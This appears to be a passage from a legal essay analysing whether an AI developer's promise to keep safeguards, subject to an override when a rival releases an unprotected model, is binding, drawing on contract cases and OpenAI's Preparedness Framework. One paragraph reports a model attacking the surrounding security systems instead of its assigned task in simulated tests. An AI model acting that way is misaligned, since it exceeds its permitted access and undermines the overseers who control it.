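The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that theory in *BRC Rubber & Plastics, Incorporated v. Continental Carbon Company* (2015). It found that BRC did not have to buy any carbon black from Continental. BRC could have made its own or stopped using the material, and it could have bought from a more expensive supplier without telling Continental, because the clause covered only better offers. In the court's view, Continental had a right of first refusal.

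The trial court ruled that the agreement was an unenforceable "buyer's option," because a buyer who need not buy has normally promised nothing. The Seventh Circuit reversed again in *BRC Rubber & Plastics, Inc. v. Continental Carbon Co.* (2018). *Buyer's Failed Claim of Breach of Requirements Contract Takes a Strange Turn* (2018), an account by the law firm Masuda Funai that quotes the opinion at length, explains the reasoning. Before BRC could accept a lower price from another supplier, it had to let Continental match it. That limit on BRC's freedom was consideration for Continental's promise to supply 1.8 million pounds a year. Judge Ripple wrote that the value of a right of first refusal "is not undermined by its conditional nature," and he declined to ask how much the right was worth.

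BRC had a lighter duty than the developer in the hospital example would have under an outside trigger. BRC owed Continental only a chance to respond, and only once a competitor made a better offer, while the developer owes the hospital level 3 safeguards from the first day. If BRC's promise was consideration, the developer's should be too. But the ruling applied Indiana law, and courts elsewhere might be less willing to find consideration in such a small restraint.

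The two clauses also differ in who decides what happens after the competitor acts. Under "Meet or Release," Continental, which stood to lose BRC's business, could keep it by matching the offer. A rival-release clause typically gives the choice to the developer, and the hospital can only wait for the decision. The parties could borrow the commercial model by requiring the developer to offer the hospital continued level 3 protection at a stated price before lowering any protection. The hospital would then have an option of some value, which a bare trigger does not give it.

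Supply contracts often limit the effect of a competing offer as well. In one sample in Law Insider's *Common use of COMPETITIVE PRICES Clause in Contracts*, the buyer's commitment shrinks only by the quantity it buys from the cheaper source. If the seller instead matches the lower price, it may return to its original price as soon as the competing price ends. An equivalent clause for safeguards would let the developer drop only the protections that the rival's model lacked, and would require it to restore them if the rival added them or withdrew the model. The parties have to write these limits themselves, because an outside trigger does not supply them.

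### Proving the competing offer

The party who needs the event to have happened generally bears the burden of proving it. Maccalum wanted the third catalogue, so it had to allege that its price was no higher than its competitors'. It did not yet have to prove this, because the trial court had dismissed the case on the petition alone and the appeals court assumed the allegations were true. DiBenedetto would have relied on his inability to pay as an excuse, so he would have had to prove it.

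The same division appears in *M&G Polymers USA, LLC v. Carestream Health, Inc.* (2009), a Delaware case under New York law. Carestream, which made medical imaging film, had taken over a four-year contract to buy plastic resin pellets from M&G. Starting January 1, 2008, a meet-competition clause let Carestream present a competing offer for products of comparable quality, in at least the same volumes, and ask M&G for a price adjustment.

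In the summer of 2007, Carestream told M&G that it would not buy M&G's pellets that year, saying they caused problems on its machines. For 2008, it wanted M&G to guarantee that the pellets would work and to match the price of Eastman Chemical's resin powder. When M&G sued, Carestream raised the meet-competition clause as an affirmative defense, which a defendant ordinarily has to prove.

Judge Ableman ruled against Carestream on this defense without a trial. The clause was not yet available when the alleged breach took place, and Carestream conceded that it had never invoked the clause. The lower price may well have been genuine, but that made no difference because Carestream had not met the clause's terms.

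She left the jury the further question of whether Carestream had acted in good faith. M&G had produced internal messages suggesting that Carestream was looking for "any hint of trouble" with the pellets and wanted to leave the contract to get better prices from Eastman sooner. Carestream appealed the judgments that followed, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed them in *Carestream Health, Inc. v. M&G Polymers USA, LLC* (2010).

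Some contracts specify in advance what proof is required. The same Law Insider sample applies only if the buyer provides "satisfactory evidence" that it can get a like product at a lower price. Another sample, from Law Insider's *Common use of Meet or Release Clause in Contracts*, allows the buyer to notify the seller of the lower cost and gives the seller a reasonable time, up to 90 days, to match it. BRC's clause was much looser because it referred to an offer that BRC "believe[d]" was better.

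By analogy, a developer that lowered a hospital's safeguards would have to prove that a rival had released a model of similar ability without comparable safeguards. The release would be easy to prove, but the lack of safeguards would be harder because a rival may keep many of its protections secret, and a developer that guessed wrong would be in breach. Safeguards also lack a common unit like price, which lets a printer show a court that it bid $9.95 and somebody else bid $11.

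### A ship the promisor might not buy

In *Scott v. Moragues Lumber Co.* (1918), the condition was the promisor's own act. Scott offered to charter a ship to a lumber company if he bought the ship. According to the complaint, the company accepted and Scott bought the ship, but he then chartered it to someone else. He argued that the contract was void because he had been free not to buy the ship, so his promise had depended on his own will.

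The Supreme Court of Alabama upheld a verdict for the lumber company. Justice Sayre wrote that a valid contract may depend on an event "even though the event may depend upon the will of the party" who later wants to escape the contract. Scott did not have to buy the ship, but once he did, the contract bound him as if it had never been conditional. The company could recover the difference between the agreed price of transport and the market price, even though it had no cargo ready when the bargain was made.

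This is hard to reconcile with the example of the owner who promises to sell her car if she mows the lawn, whose promise is probably illusory, because both events lie within the promisor's power. The best explanation is probably that Scott had to give up the ship and whatever he could earn from it to avoid serving the lumber company, while the car owner only has to leave her grass uncut. Scott resembles the seller in the Restatement's illustration who can refuse one buyer only by refusing them all. The resemblance is imperfect, because the lumber company had no obvious reason to pay Scott not to own a ship, and the opinion doesn't say that it did.

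The same court later distinguished *Scott* by its subject matter in *Vinson v. Little Bear Sawmills* (1927). The plaintiffs in *Vinson* were to transport logs that the defendants would cut and deliver as they desired, and the court found no binding obligation to deliver more. It also repeated an earlier suggestion that a contract may be void if it is "wholly conditioned upon the will or wish" of one party. Scott made one large purchase for reasons well beyond the charter, whereas a mill that decides each day whether to send another load makes no separate commitment that would bind it.

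William Herbert Page's treatise on contracts tests an agreement by who benefits from the condition. The agreement is sound if one party's failure to act gives the other party a right to end it. If a party can discharge itself by acting or not acting, and has no other duty, Page thought it apparently improper to call the agreement a contract. By this test, Scott's promise looks doubtful until he bought the ship, which may be why Sayre emphasized the purchase so heavily.

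### Chance, will and a mixture of the two

Legal systems descended from Roman law have long classified conditions by who controls them. These systems don't require consideration, so the classification serves some of the same purposes as the rules on illusory promises in the United States. Until its reform in 2016, the French Civil Code divided conditions into three classes. A casual condition, such as rain, depends on chance and is outside both parties' power. A potestative condition is one a party can bring about or prevent. A mixed condition depends on the will of both one party and a third person.

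The old French code made an obligation void if it depended on a potestative condition controlled by the debtor, the person who owes the performance. French lawyers did not apply this literally. They treated "if I wish" as void but "if I sell my house" as generally valid, because selling a house has consequences of its own. The reformed code drops the three classes of condition. Under article 1304-2, an obligation is void if its condition depends on the debtor's will alone.

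*Scott* is easier to explain in these terms. The condition was mixed because Scott could not buy a ship without a seller. DiBenedetto's ability to pay would often be a mixed condition too, since a buyer who needs a loan depends on a lender. A rival's release is a casual condition if the developer has no part in it, and at most a mixed one if the developer's conduct also matters. Neither kind of condition makes the obligation void, so a developer's influence over its rivals would not by itself make its promise void.

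Louisiana, whose private law is partly French in origin, once used the same three classes. Article 1770 of its current code instead distinguishes a suspensive condition, which must occur before a duty takes effect, from a resolutory condition, which ends an existing duty. A suspensive condition that depends solely on the debtor's whim makes the obligation void. The obligation remains valid if a resolutory condition depends solely on the debtor's will, but the debtor must exercise that will in good faith.

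An override clause is naturally read as resolutory, because it ends or reduces a duty that already exists. Louisiana law might therefore uphold the promise of level 3 safeguards in the hospital's contract even if the override is unconditioned, although that promise fails under the Restatement. The developer would then be liable if it suspended the safeguards in bad faith. An outside trigger would matter less for whether the promise binds than for whether the developer had an acceptable reason to end it.

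### Causing or preventing the event

A party who wrongly prevents a condition from occurring, or wrongly brings one about, cannot rely on the result. American lawyers usually call this the prevention doctrine. Under section 245 of the Second Restatement, if a promisor's breach contributes materially to the failure of a condition, the law excuses the condition and the promisor must perform. The doctrine is clearly aimed at conduct like that of a buyer who spends his money on a boat and then says he cannot pay. Courts commonly reach a similar result when a purchase depends on a mortgage and the buyer never applies for one.

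In *Scott*, for example, the lumber company was supposed to name the port where the ship would load, and Scott objected that it had not done so. But he had never told the company that he had bought the ship. Sayre held that his failure to tell it excused the company, which had no reason to name a port until it knew there was a ship to send there.

The broken promise can be an implied one. In *Patterson v. Meyerhofer* (1912), decided by New York's highest court, a man agreed to sell several houses that he expected to buy at a foreclosure auction, as his buyer knew. Before the auction she told him that she would not carry out the contract and meant to buy the houses for herself, and she then outbid him. The court held that she had broken an implied promise not to stop him from getting the houses. Outbidding someone at an auction is normally lawful competition, but it was wrongful here because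 of her contract with him.

A rival-release clause raises the opposite concern, that the developer will cause an event rather than prevent one. Under section 230 of the Second Restatement, an event that would otherwise end a promisor's duty does not do so if it results from the promisor's breach of its duty of good faith and fair dealing. Article 1304-3 of the French code similarly treats a resolutory condition as not having occurred if the party who stands to gain from the condition provoked it.

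### A developer that speeds up a race

Suppose the developer launches a powerful model in June, several months ahead of its announced schedule. A rival, afraid of losing customers, rushes out its own model in August without comparable safeguards. The developer then lowers the hospital's safeguards under the trigger clause. The hospital objects that the developer helped cause the release it is relying on to justify the change.

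The hospital may be right about causation in the ordinary sense. If the rival's emails show that it moved its launch forward in response to the June release, the developer influenced at least the timing. That would not be enough under section 230, which also requires that the developer acted in bad faith toward the hospital. Both parties knew when they signed that the developer was competing with other companies, and the hospital presumably did not pay it to slow down. The rival also chose to leave out the safeguards, when it could have released a protected model or waited.

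Motive could change this. In the Carestream case, Judge Ableman quoted a test under which a buyer that cuts its orders must have reasons "independent of the terms of the contract." The test comes from the law on contracts for a buyer's requirements, so it applies here only by analogy. Winning customers would be an independent reason for launching early, but escaping the cost of the hospital's safeguards would not. Internal messages showing that the developer hoped to provoke an unprotected release so that it could drop level 3 would be as damaging as Carestream's were, though few developers would try to save $10,000 a month so indirectly.

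The hospital's case would be much stronger if the developer had taken part in the release, for example by licensing its own model to the rival knowing that the rival would remove the protections, or by agreeing with the rival that each would lower its safeguards after the other did. Carelessness is harder to classify. If poor security let thieves steal the developer's model and a competitor released a copy, the developer would have contributed heavily to the event without wanting it. The hospital would probably need to show that the poor security itself breached the contract. Article 1304-3 doesn't mention fault, but "provoked" is a strong word and seems a poor description of either a theft or an ordinary product launch.

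Even if the hospital's argument succeeded, it might recover little if the rival would have released the model anyway. Suppose the developer wrongly provoked the August release, but the rival had already planned to launch the same unprotected model in October. The developer's wrongdoing then brought the release forward by two months. At $10,000 a month for level 3, the hospital could reasonably claim $20,000 for August and September, and the trigger would apply from October on. The commentary to section 245 puts the burden of proof on the party in breach, so by the same reasoning the developer would have to prove the October plan, probably with documents that only its rival holds.

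A hospital worried about any of this would do better to write exclusions into the contract. The clause could exclude a competitor's release that uses the developer's own technology or follows an unprotected release by the developer. The second exclusion would cover some of what people mean by a race, without requiring the hospital to prove anyone's motive.

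## Outside events that the promisor judges for itself

A developer doesn't control whether a rival releases a model, but it may control the finding that a release has happened. Suppose its contract with the hospital says that it may lower the level 3 safeguards "if we determine that another developer has released a model of similar ability without comparable safeguards." The developer's own determination then frees it to lower them. OpenAI's published clause also leaves the finding to the company, which undertakes to "rigorously confirm" a change in the risk first. If the developer could determine whatever it liked, it would resemble an owner who promises to sell her car if she decides that it has rained, and who is free to decide that it hasn't even during a downpour.

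Under the Second Restatement's comments on section 227, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, a party's own judgment is within that party's control. A promisor's honest satisfaction with the other side's work is within the promisor's control, an architect's satisfaction is within a third party's, and the accidental destruction of goods is within nobody's. So the developer controls the determination even though it doesn't control the release. Section 76(2) might then make the promise one of alternative performances, in which the developer either keeps the safeguards or announces a finding and drops them. Announcing a finding would not burden the developer, so the promise would be illusory unless something limits what the developer may find.

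### Leases satisfactory to the buyer

Landowners have made much the same argument against buyers who had to pay only if they were satisfied with something. Peter Mattei planned to build a shopping center next to land that belonged to Amelia Hopper. She offered to sell him the land for $57,500, and he accepted. He would pay $1,000 down and have 120 days to examine the title and complete the purchase. The agreement ended, "Subject to Coldwell Banker & Company obtaining leases satisfactory to the purchaser." Mattei wanted tenants for the shopping center before he finally committed himself to buying the land.

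Before the 120 days were up, Hopper's attorney told Mattei that she would not sell on those terms. She later learned that he had satisfactory leases and was offering the rest of the price. She still didn't transfer the land, so he sued. The trial court found the agreement "illusory." Only Mattei could say whether a lease satisfied him, so he could apparently get out of the agreement by calling every lease unsatisfactory.

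In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), the Supreme Court of California reversed, with one justice dissenting. Justice Spence agreed that a promise is illusory if it leaves someone free to withdraw "at his own unrestricted pleasure," but held that Mattei's duty to judge the leases in good faith was adequate consideration. He quoted a comment in the First Restatement that a promisor is excused only by genuine dissatisfaction with the performance, not by dissatisfaction with the contract.

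Suppose Coldwell Banker had found reliable tenants at the rents Mattei hoped for, while the price of similar land nearby had fallen to $45,000. Mattei might well have wanted to get out of the deal, but his complaint would have been about the price of the land, not the leases. If he had refused to buy, Hopper could have sued, and a letter from Mattei praising the tenants would have been strong evidence against him.

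The trial court had relied on two earlier California opinions about buyers who reserved a right to approve something, such as a building's apartments. The judges in those cases had looked for an objective standard, found none, and called the buyers' promises illusory. Spence disapproved of this reasoning because it overlooked good faith, which is also a standard. He also thought it didn't matter that the leases were not part of what Hopper had promised Mattei. The hospital likewise doesn't provide a rival's safeguards, but the developer's duty to judge them honestly can still support its promise.

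### A feasibility report the buyer never got

In 1978 the Omni Group, a real estate developer, offered John Clark and his wife $2,000 an acre for about 59 acres. The purchase depended on a feasibility report by an engineer and an architect, whom Omni would choose and pay. If the report was "satisfactory to purchaser," Omni had to notify the Clarks within fifteen days of their acceptance. Without that notice, the deal was void.

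Omni then decided to go ahead without a report and told the Clarks. The two sides agreed on some further terms, but the Clarks consulted an attorney and refused to sell. They argued that the report clause had made Omni's promise illusory from the start. If so, dropping the clause could not help Omni, because a party cannot create a contract by waiving the condition that makes its promise illusory.

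In *Omni Group, Inc. v. Seattle-First National Bank* (1982), a Washington appeals case, Judge James found two conditions in the clause. First, Omni had to try in good faith to obtain the kind of report that real estate developers commonly use, much as a buyer who needs a loan has to apply for one. Second, the report had to be satisfactory. James did not decide whether it had to satisfy Omni itself or a reasonable person, because neither reading made the promise illusory.

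The notice provision seemed to let Omni cancel more easily, by staying silent. James held that it could do so only if the report was unsatisfactory. Otherwise, Omni had to give notice and buy the land. The trial court had ruled for Clark, but the appeals court told it to order the sale.

A developer that reserves the right to determine what a rival has done would probably also have to investigate before deciding. If it lowered the hospital's safeguards after reading a rumor online, it would not have made the determination the contract calls for. LexPlug's *Locke v. Warner Bros., Inc.*, a summary of a 1997 California case, supports this. Warner Bros. had a development deal with Sondra Locke that let it reject her proposals if it found them unsatisfactory. The court held that Warner would breach the deal if it categorically refused to consider her proposals on their merits, even if it paid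 her everything the contract required.

### Honest dissatisfaction and reasonable dissatisfaction

Courts apply one of two standards to these conditions. Under the honesty standard, the promisor may withdraw if it is genuinely dissatisfied, however strange its reasons. Under the stricter reasonableness standard, it may withdraw only if a reasonable person in its position would have been dissatisfied. Section 228 of the Second Restatement states a preference for the reasonableness standard wherever applying it is "practicable".

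A dispute over the walls of a Chevrolet plant in Muncie, Indiana, shows how strong this preference can be. Morin, a subcontractor, put up aluminum siding that looked uneven when viewed in bright sunlight from an acute angle. General Motors' representative rejected it, and Baystone, the contractor, refused to pay the remaining $23,000. The contract said that decisions on quality "shall rest strictly with the Owner" and that decisions on "artistic effect" were final. The jury still had to decide whether a reasonable owner would have been satisfied, and it found for Morin.

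The Seventh Circuit affirmed in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.* (1983), where Judge Posner contrasted a portrait with a shipment of pig iron. Someone who commissions a portrait wants it to please him and not a jury, so he only has to be honest in rejecting it. A steel plant's manager could not reject iron because he disliked its shape, even if the contract left acceptance strictly to the plant. Posner reasoned that judges should approximate what the parties would have agreed to if they had foreseen the dispute. Morin would have wanted a higher price for the risk that General Motors would reject ordinary factory siding on a whim, and General Motors had little reason to pay for the right to do so.

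Section 228 states only a preference about interpretation. Posner would have upheld even an unreasonable rejection if the parties had intended to let General Motors' representative apply his personal taste. Some older decisions routinely gave the buyer that freedom. In 1888, the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Eastern Michigan called the buyer "the sole arbiter of his own satisfaction," even when the question was whether a machine worked.

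Judging another company's safeguards is partly like judging the siding and partly like judging Mattei's leases. Spence applied the honesty standard because a lease has too many features for a reasonable-person test, including its length, the rent and the tenant's finances. Safeguards also vary in many ways. A rival might refuse more dangerous requests than the developer does but check its customers less carefully and guard its model poorly against theft. A court could conclude that weighing these differences is a matter of judgment, so the developer's finding need only be honest.

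The reasonableness standard seems better, though. Mattei's leases had to suit his own shopping center, while the strength of a rival's safeguards doesn't depend on the developer's plans or tastes. Engineers outside the company can test the rival's model and compare results, so this is a technical question that "other knowledgeable persons can judge," in the words of the Indiana rule Posner quoted. The developer also saves money if it finds the rival's safeguards weak. A hospital paying for protection probably wouldn't agree to be bound by an unreasonable finding, at least without a lower price.

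Suppose the developer sends 1,000 dangerous requests to both models. Its own model, with level 3 in place, answers 20 of them, and the rival's model answers 700. The developer could reasonably find that the rival lacks comparable safeguards. If the rival's model had answered 30, that finding would be hard to defend as reasonable, although an unusually strict developer might honestly believe it.

The standard applies to a person in the developer's position, so it allows for facts the developer could not have known, such as a rival's secret monitoring system. A wrong guess about such protections would breach a clause that depends on the release itself, but a reasonable mistake does not breach a clause that depends on the developer's determination.

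The table shows when the developer could lower its safeguards under each version of the clause.

| What happened | The release itself must have occurred | The developer must reasonably find that it occurred | The developer must honestly find that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival released an unprotected model, and the developer's tests showed this | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rival had secret protections that careful testing missed | No | Yes | Yes |
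| The developer carelessly misread its test results but believed them | No | No | Probably |
| The developer knew that the rival's safeguards were comparable | No | No | No |

Even the honesty standard rules out the conduct in the last row. As in *Mattei*, that limit keeps the promise from being illusory, though it protects the hospital much less than a clause about the release itself would.

The parties could also have an independent testing organization make the finding instead of the developer. Construction contracts often give an architect a similar role. According to illustrations reprinted in Open Casebook, an owner who promised to pay if his architect was satisfied owes nothing if the architect is honestly dissatisfied, even when other experts disagree. But if the architect doesn't inspect the work properly, or makes a gross mistake about the facts, the owner has to pay if the architect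 ought reasonably to have been satisfied. The builder can also recover if the architect colludes with the owner to refuse approval. A tester's finding would be about as far outside the developer's control as the release, as long as the two did not collude.

### Whether implied honesty makes the trigger redundant

The court in *Mattei* saved the promise by reading a duty of good faith into a clause that didn't mention one. Under section 205 of the Second Restatement, every contract imposes a duty of good faith and fair dealing, so a court could presumably supply the same duty when a developer reserves an unconditioned override. "We may lower or suspend these safeguards at any time" would then mean "at any time, in good faith," and the hospital would have a contract even without an outside trigger. If the developer judges the trigger for itself, it might owe the hospital little more than honesty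 with or without the trigger, so including one would seem to add almost nothing.

This objection is serious because courts do rescue some promises by implying good faith, but they don't do it reliably. In October 1980, an independent trucker named Caesar De Los Santos agreed to haul sugar beets for the Great Western Sugar Company until February 15, 1981. He had to provide trucks, fuel, labor and insurance, and to carry "such tonnage of beets as may be loaded by the Company." He knew that other truckers had identical contracts. In early December, the company told him it no longer needed him. He sued for lost profits and for the loss from having to sell his trucks.

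The trucker cited section 205, among other provisions, but he lost. In *De Los Santos v. Great Western Sugar Co.* (1984), the Nebraska Supreme Court found that the company had promised to pay for the beets it loaded but had not promised to load any. The dates in the contract showed how long the promises would last and did not guarantee him work until February. An agreement that depends on one party's "wish, will, or pleasure" is unenforceable, and LexPlug's *De Los Santos v. Great Western Sugar Company* explains that this rule applied to the unperformed part of the contract. The company had already paid him for the beets he had hauled.

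Mattei had to form an opinion about some leases, which he could do honestly or dishonestly. Great Western could stop loading De Los Santos's trucks without forming an opinion about anything. An override with no conditions is closer to Great Western's beet contract, because the developer can use it without reaching any conclusion about the world.

Courts are also reluctant to limit discretion that a contract grants in plain words when the contract is enforceable without that limit. In *Third Story Music, Inc. v. Waits* (1995), a company had bought the rights to the singer Tom Waits's recordings and could either market them or refrain from doing so. The California court declined to apply the duty of good faith to that choice because the company had paid substantial consideration. LexPlug's *Third Story Music, Inc. v. Waits* describes courts as leaving such discretion unrestricted only if other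 consideration keeps the promise from being illusory. Business Law Today's *In Drafting Contracts, the Grant of Discretion Usually Wins the Day* describes a similar result for Disney, which could let an affiliated company use a songwriter's work without charging a fee that would have earned him royalties.

These rulings weaken the objection in the usual case, where the developer's promise of access to the model already supports the contract. A court that followed Epstein would not need to add good faith to the override, and the developer could drop the safeguards for any reason. The objection is more persuasive when the hospital is buying only safeguards, because a court might then imply good faith to save the contract. Even there, *De Los Santos* suggests that some courts would refuse to enforce the contract.

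If a court did add a duty of good faith to the unconditioned override, and the developer dropped to level 2 in September, the hospital would have to show that the developer had a bad motive. It is hard to say which motives would count as bad, since saving money is an ordinary business reason. Hopper was protected because Mattei could not use the leases as a pretext for leaving a contract he had come to regret. The hospital would lack that protection, because a developer that may lower its safeguards "at any time" has apparently reserved the right to act on that kind of regret.

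An outside trigger gives the hospital a fact against which to test the developer's decision, even when the developer judges the trigger for itself, whereas under bare discretion the hospital could examine only the developer's motive. The hospital can ask which rival model the developer had in mind, when it was released and what the developer's tests showed. If no rival released a model that summer, the developer will have great difficulty defending its finding, and the hospital may never need to see the developer's internal emails. If a rival did release one, the court can compare the finding with the evidence the developer had.

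This advantage depends on choosing an event that a court can identify. In 1986 Pacific Bell promised to reassign and retrain managers whose jobs it eliminated, and to keep this policy as long as no change would "materially affect Pacific Bell's business plan achievement." The company ended the policy in 1992, and when former managers sued, it chose not to offer further evidence that such a change had occurred. The California Supreme Court ruled for the company 4–3 in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). Justice Chin's majority opinion held that an employer may end a policy whose condition is of "indefinite duration" without showing that the stated event has happened, as long as it waits a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and leaves vested benefits alone.

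The majority in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* did not think the condition described an ascertainable event, which the dissent called a "false premise" on which the whole ruling rested. The hospital's position is stronger than the managers' because its contract has a fixed term of one year, and a rival's release is easier to identify than a material effect on a business plan. The phrase "comparable safeguards" is much vaguer. The parties could make it more precise by naming the tests in advance and agreeing, for example, that a rival's safeguards are not comparable if its model answers more than 100 of the 1,000 dangerous requests.

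## OpenAI's clause on a rival's release without comparable safeguards

OpenAI's clause about rivals, section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework ("Marginal risk"), also depends on the phrase "comparable safeguards," and OpenAI gives no test for it. The clause allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires after another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without similar ones. Unlike the hospital's contract, which has only a trigger, the clause limits how far OpenAI may lower them.

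The April 15, 2025 version of the framework still appears to be in force, because OpenAI does not seem to have published its planned rewrite by early December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3, applies the 2025 thresholds. In section 4.4 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI did not breach the framework by missing this expectation, because it had not promised the update.

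### What the rival has to do

Section 4.3 applies if another frontier developer "develop[s] or release[s]" a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to "the ones we have committed to." The capability must fall in one of the three areas OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

A rival can trigger the clause by developing a system, even if it never releases it. OpenAI's post announcing the framework mentioned only the narrower case of a rival that "releases" a system. The difference matters most for AI research, because a company could use a powerful research system internally without releasing it. One sign of Critical capability in that area is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. If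 OpenAI has such a model, it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It lists this halt among its "safeguard guidelines," so a rival's unreleased system could arguably entitle OpenAI to relax even the halt.

The clause compares a rival's safeguards with those OpenAI has committed to, not the ones it uses. That makes the comparison harder, because OpenAI mostly commits to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, not to use particular safeguards. An appendix gives examples of safeguards, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as "a definitive checklist." Anyone judging whether a rival's safeguards are comparable therefore has to decide how much protection OpenAI's vague standard requires.

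This wording makes it harder for OpenAI to lower its safeguards gradually. Suppose OpenAI requires that its models answer no more than 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests. A rival releases a model that answers 300, and OpenAI raises its limit to 200. A second rival then releases a model that answers 210. That model's safeguards would not have been comparable to OpenAI's under the old limit, but they probably are under the new one, so OpenAI could not relax its limit again unless a rival released a model with clearly weaker safeguards.

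### Confirming that it happened

OpenAI may change its requirements only if it is "able to rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model without comparable safeguards. If the rival's secrecy prevents confirmation, the requirements don't change. This is stricter than a clause that applies whenever the developer "determines" that such a release has happened. Other engineers can also assess whether OpenAI's confirmation was rigorous, which would help a hospital argue that the finding has to be reasonable as well as honest.

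The rival's capability may be hard to measure if its model refuses some of the test questions. When OpenAI tests its own models, it can use versions that rarely refuse, or it can adjust for refusals. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, for example, Astra scored 63 percent, well below the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent. OpenAI would usually have only the public version of a rival's model and would have to guess whether the model could have answered the questions it refused. A model with no safeguards is easier to test because it seldom refuses. The doubtful cases are models with partial safeguards, and people will also disagree about whether those safeguards are comparable.

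Section 4.3 leaves unclear what OpenAI has to confirm. It describes a rival's action, adds that the action "could" raise the risk of severe harm in the world, and then requires confirmation that "such a scenario" has occurred. The scenario might be only the rival's action, or it might include the higher risk. OpenAI took the stricter view in its announcement, promising to confirm "that the risk landscape has actually changed." This seems the better reading, because if a rival builds an unprotected model but keeps it on a few isolated computers, the public is in little more danger than before. A court might use the announcement to interpret the clause, but a hospital would be safer copying that promise into its contract.

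### What OpenAI may then adjust

After confirming the rival's release, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the level of safeguards it requires "in that capability area." The word "could" makes the adjustment optional. Because the clause is limited to the same capability area, OpenAI can't use it to relax safeguards against biological weapons in response to a rival's unprotected hacking model. "Accordingly" suggests that a small change in the world justifies only a small adjustment, but OpenAI doesn't say how large an adjustment a given change would justify.

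The capability area includes both High and Critical models, so under a literal reading, a rival's release of an unprotected High model would let OpenAI lower the safeguards on its own Critical model. OpenAI reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model below the Critical threshold, solved 34. If a rival gave away a model with Sol's abilities, removing Astra's safeguards would still offer attackers much that they could not get elsewhere. The description of the event would not prevent this, so OpenAI would have to rule it out in its own risk assessment.

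### The limits on an adjustment

OpenAI may make an adjustment only if it assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm," publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate that they are.

The risk assessment has to estimate how much harm a safeguard still prevents once attackers can use another model. Suppose a safeguard on OpenAI's model stops 100 attacks a year. A rival then releases an equally capable model without protection, and 95 of the attackers switch to it. The safeguard now prevents only five attacks, so removing it would do far less harm than before the release. OpenAI would have to decide whether five more attacks is a "meaningful" increase. The clause gives no figure, and the answer may depend on whether the five are compared with zero or with the 95 attacks already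 under way.

This reasoning is much weaker for safeguards against a model that acts harmfully on its own. A malicious user who can get help from a rival's model may not need OpenAI's, but a rival's model that breaks into computers does not make OpenAI's model any less likely to do the same. In simulated tests without production safeguards, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems, instead of doing its assigned task, 56 percent of the time. Monitoring that catches such behavior is about as useful after a rival's release as before it. An honest assessment should therefore rarely justify weakening this kind of safeguard, although section 4.3 treats both kinds alike.

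OpenAI must acknowledge an adjustment, but there is no waiting period, so it could publish a short statement and lower its requirements on the same day. It would not have to explain what it had lowered or identify the rival.

OpenAI's duty to exceed the rival's protections seems to be ongoing, because it must "keep" its safeguards more protective. If the rival later adds protections, OpenAI would have to strengthen its own safeguards enough to stay ahead, though not necessarily to their original level. The duty to share information is less definite because OpenAI doesn't say who would receive the information. Full publication is unlikely, since the public summary of Astra's safeguards leaves out details that OpenAI thinks could help attackers. OpenAI would probably have to show some of its evidence to a government agency or an independent tester.

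OpenAI says it included this limit to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." The limit helps if only OpenAI has such a clause, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It would help less if the whole industry adopted the same clause. If ten developers had strong safeguards and an eleventh triggered their clauses by releasing a model with none, each of the ten would only have to stay above the eleventh, so all ten could drop to barely any safeguards. The risk assessment might not stop them, because once several have lowered their safeguards, attackers have more models to choose from, and the next reduction adds even less to the overall risk.

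### The clause in the hospital's contract

Suppose the hospital and the developer replace the bare trigger in their contract with section 4.3. The hospital still pays $100,000 for a year of level 3 safeguards, and the contract defines level 3 precisely, so the vagueness of "sufficiently minimize" is not a problem. The parties leave out the rest of the framework, including leadership's final say and the power to update. They also assume that no rival has met the trigger when they sign.

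Until a rival's release, the clause never excuses the developer from level 3, so it owes level 3 every day. That alone makes its promise consideration under section 76, as it did with the bare trigger. The new question is whether the promise would also satisfy section 77(a), which requires every alternative to be consideration by itself. A promise with a bare trigger would not, because one of the developer's alternatives after a release was to provide nothing.

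Under section 4.3, after a release, the developer may either keep level 3 or provide a lower level that stays within the limits. If the rival has level 2 safeguards, the lower level must still be better than level 2. A hospital could sensibly pay for that alone, much as a shopper might pay for a guarantee that a store's prices will always be lower than a named competitor's. Each alternative would then be consideration, so the promise would satisfy 77(a) even if a release were certain.

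The limits would also affect what the hospital could recover. As before, level 3 is worth $10,000 a month to it and level 2 is worth $6,000. The rival releases its model after eight months. The developer makes an honest assessment, announces an adjustment and then drops all its safeguards, in breach of its duty to stay above the rival. Under the usual rule, the court bases damages on the least the developer could have provided. If the rival has level 2, the hospital recovers slightly more than $24,000 for the last four months. If the clause had only a trigger and no minimum, the hospital could have recovered nothing for those months.

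If the developer drops its safeguards without telling the public, the hospital can argue that the power to lower them never arose, because public acknowledgement was a condition of using it. The developer would still owe Level 3, and the loss would be $40,000. The developer would reply that it could have made an announcement at any time, so the court should calculate damages as if it had. This reply has some force when a contract can end on notice alone. It is weaker here because the developer also had to confirm the rival's conduct and assess the risk, and a court can't assume that both would have come out in its favor. A similar defense failed for Carestream, which had never invoked its meet-competition clause.

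### A rival with no safeguards

The duty to stay more protective than the rival is worth least when the rival is most reckless. If the rival's model answers all 1,000 dangerous requests, a model that answers 999 is more protective, but no hospital would knowingly pay for that difference. Williston's objection to a promise that its maker can satisfy with something "infinitely near nothing" seems to apply to the clause, even though it appears to set a minimum.

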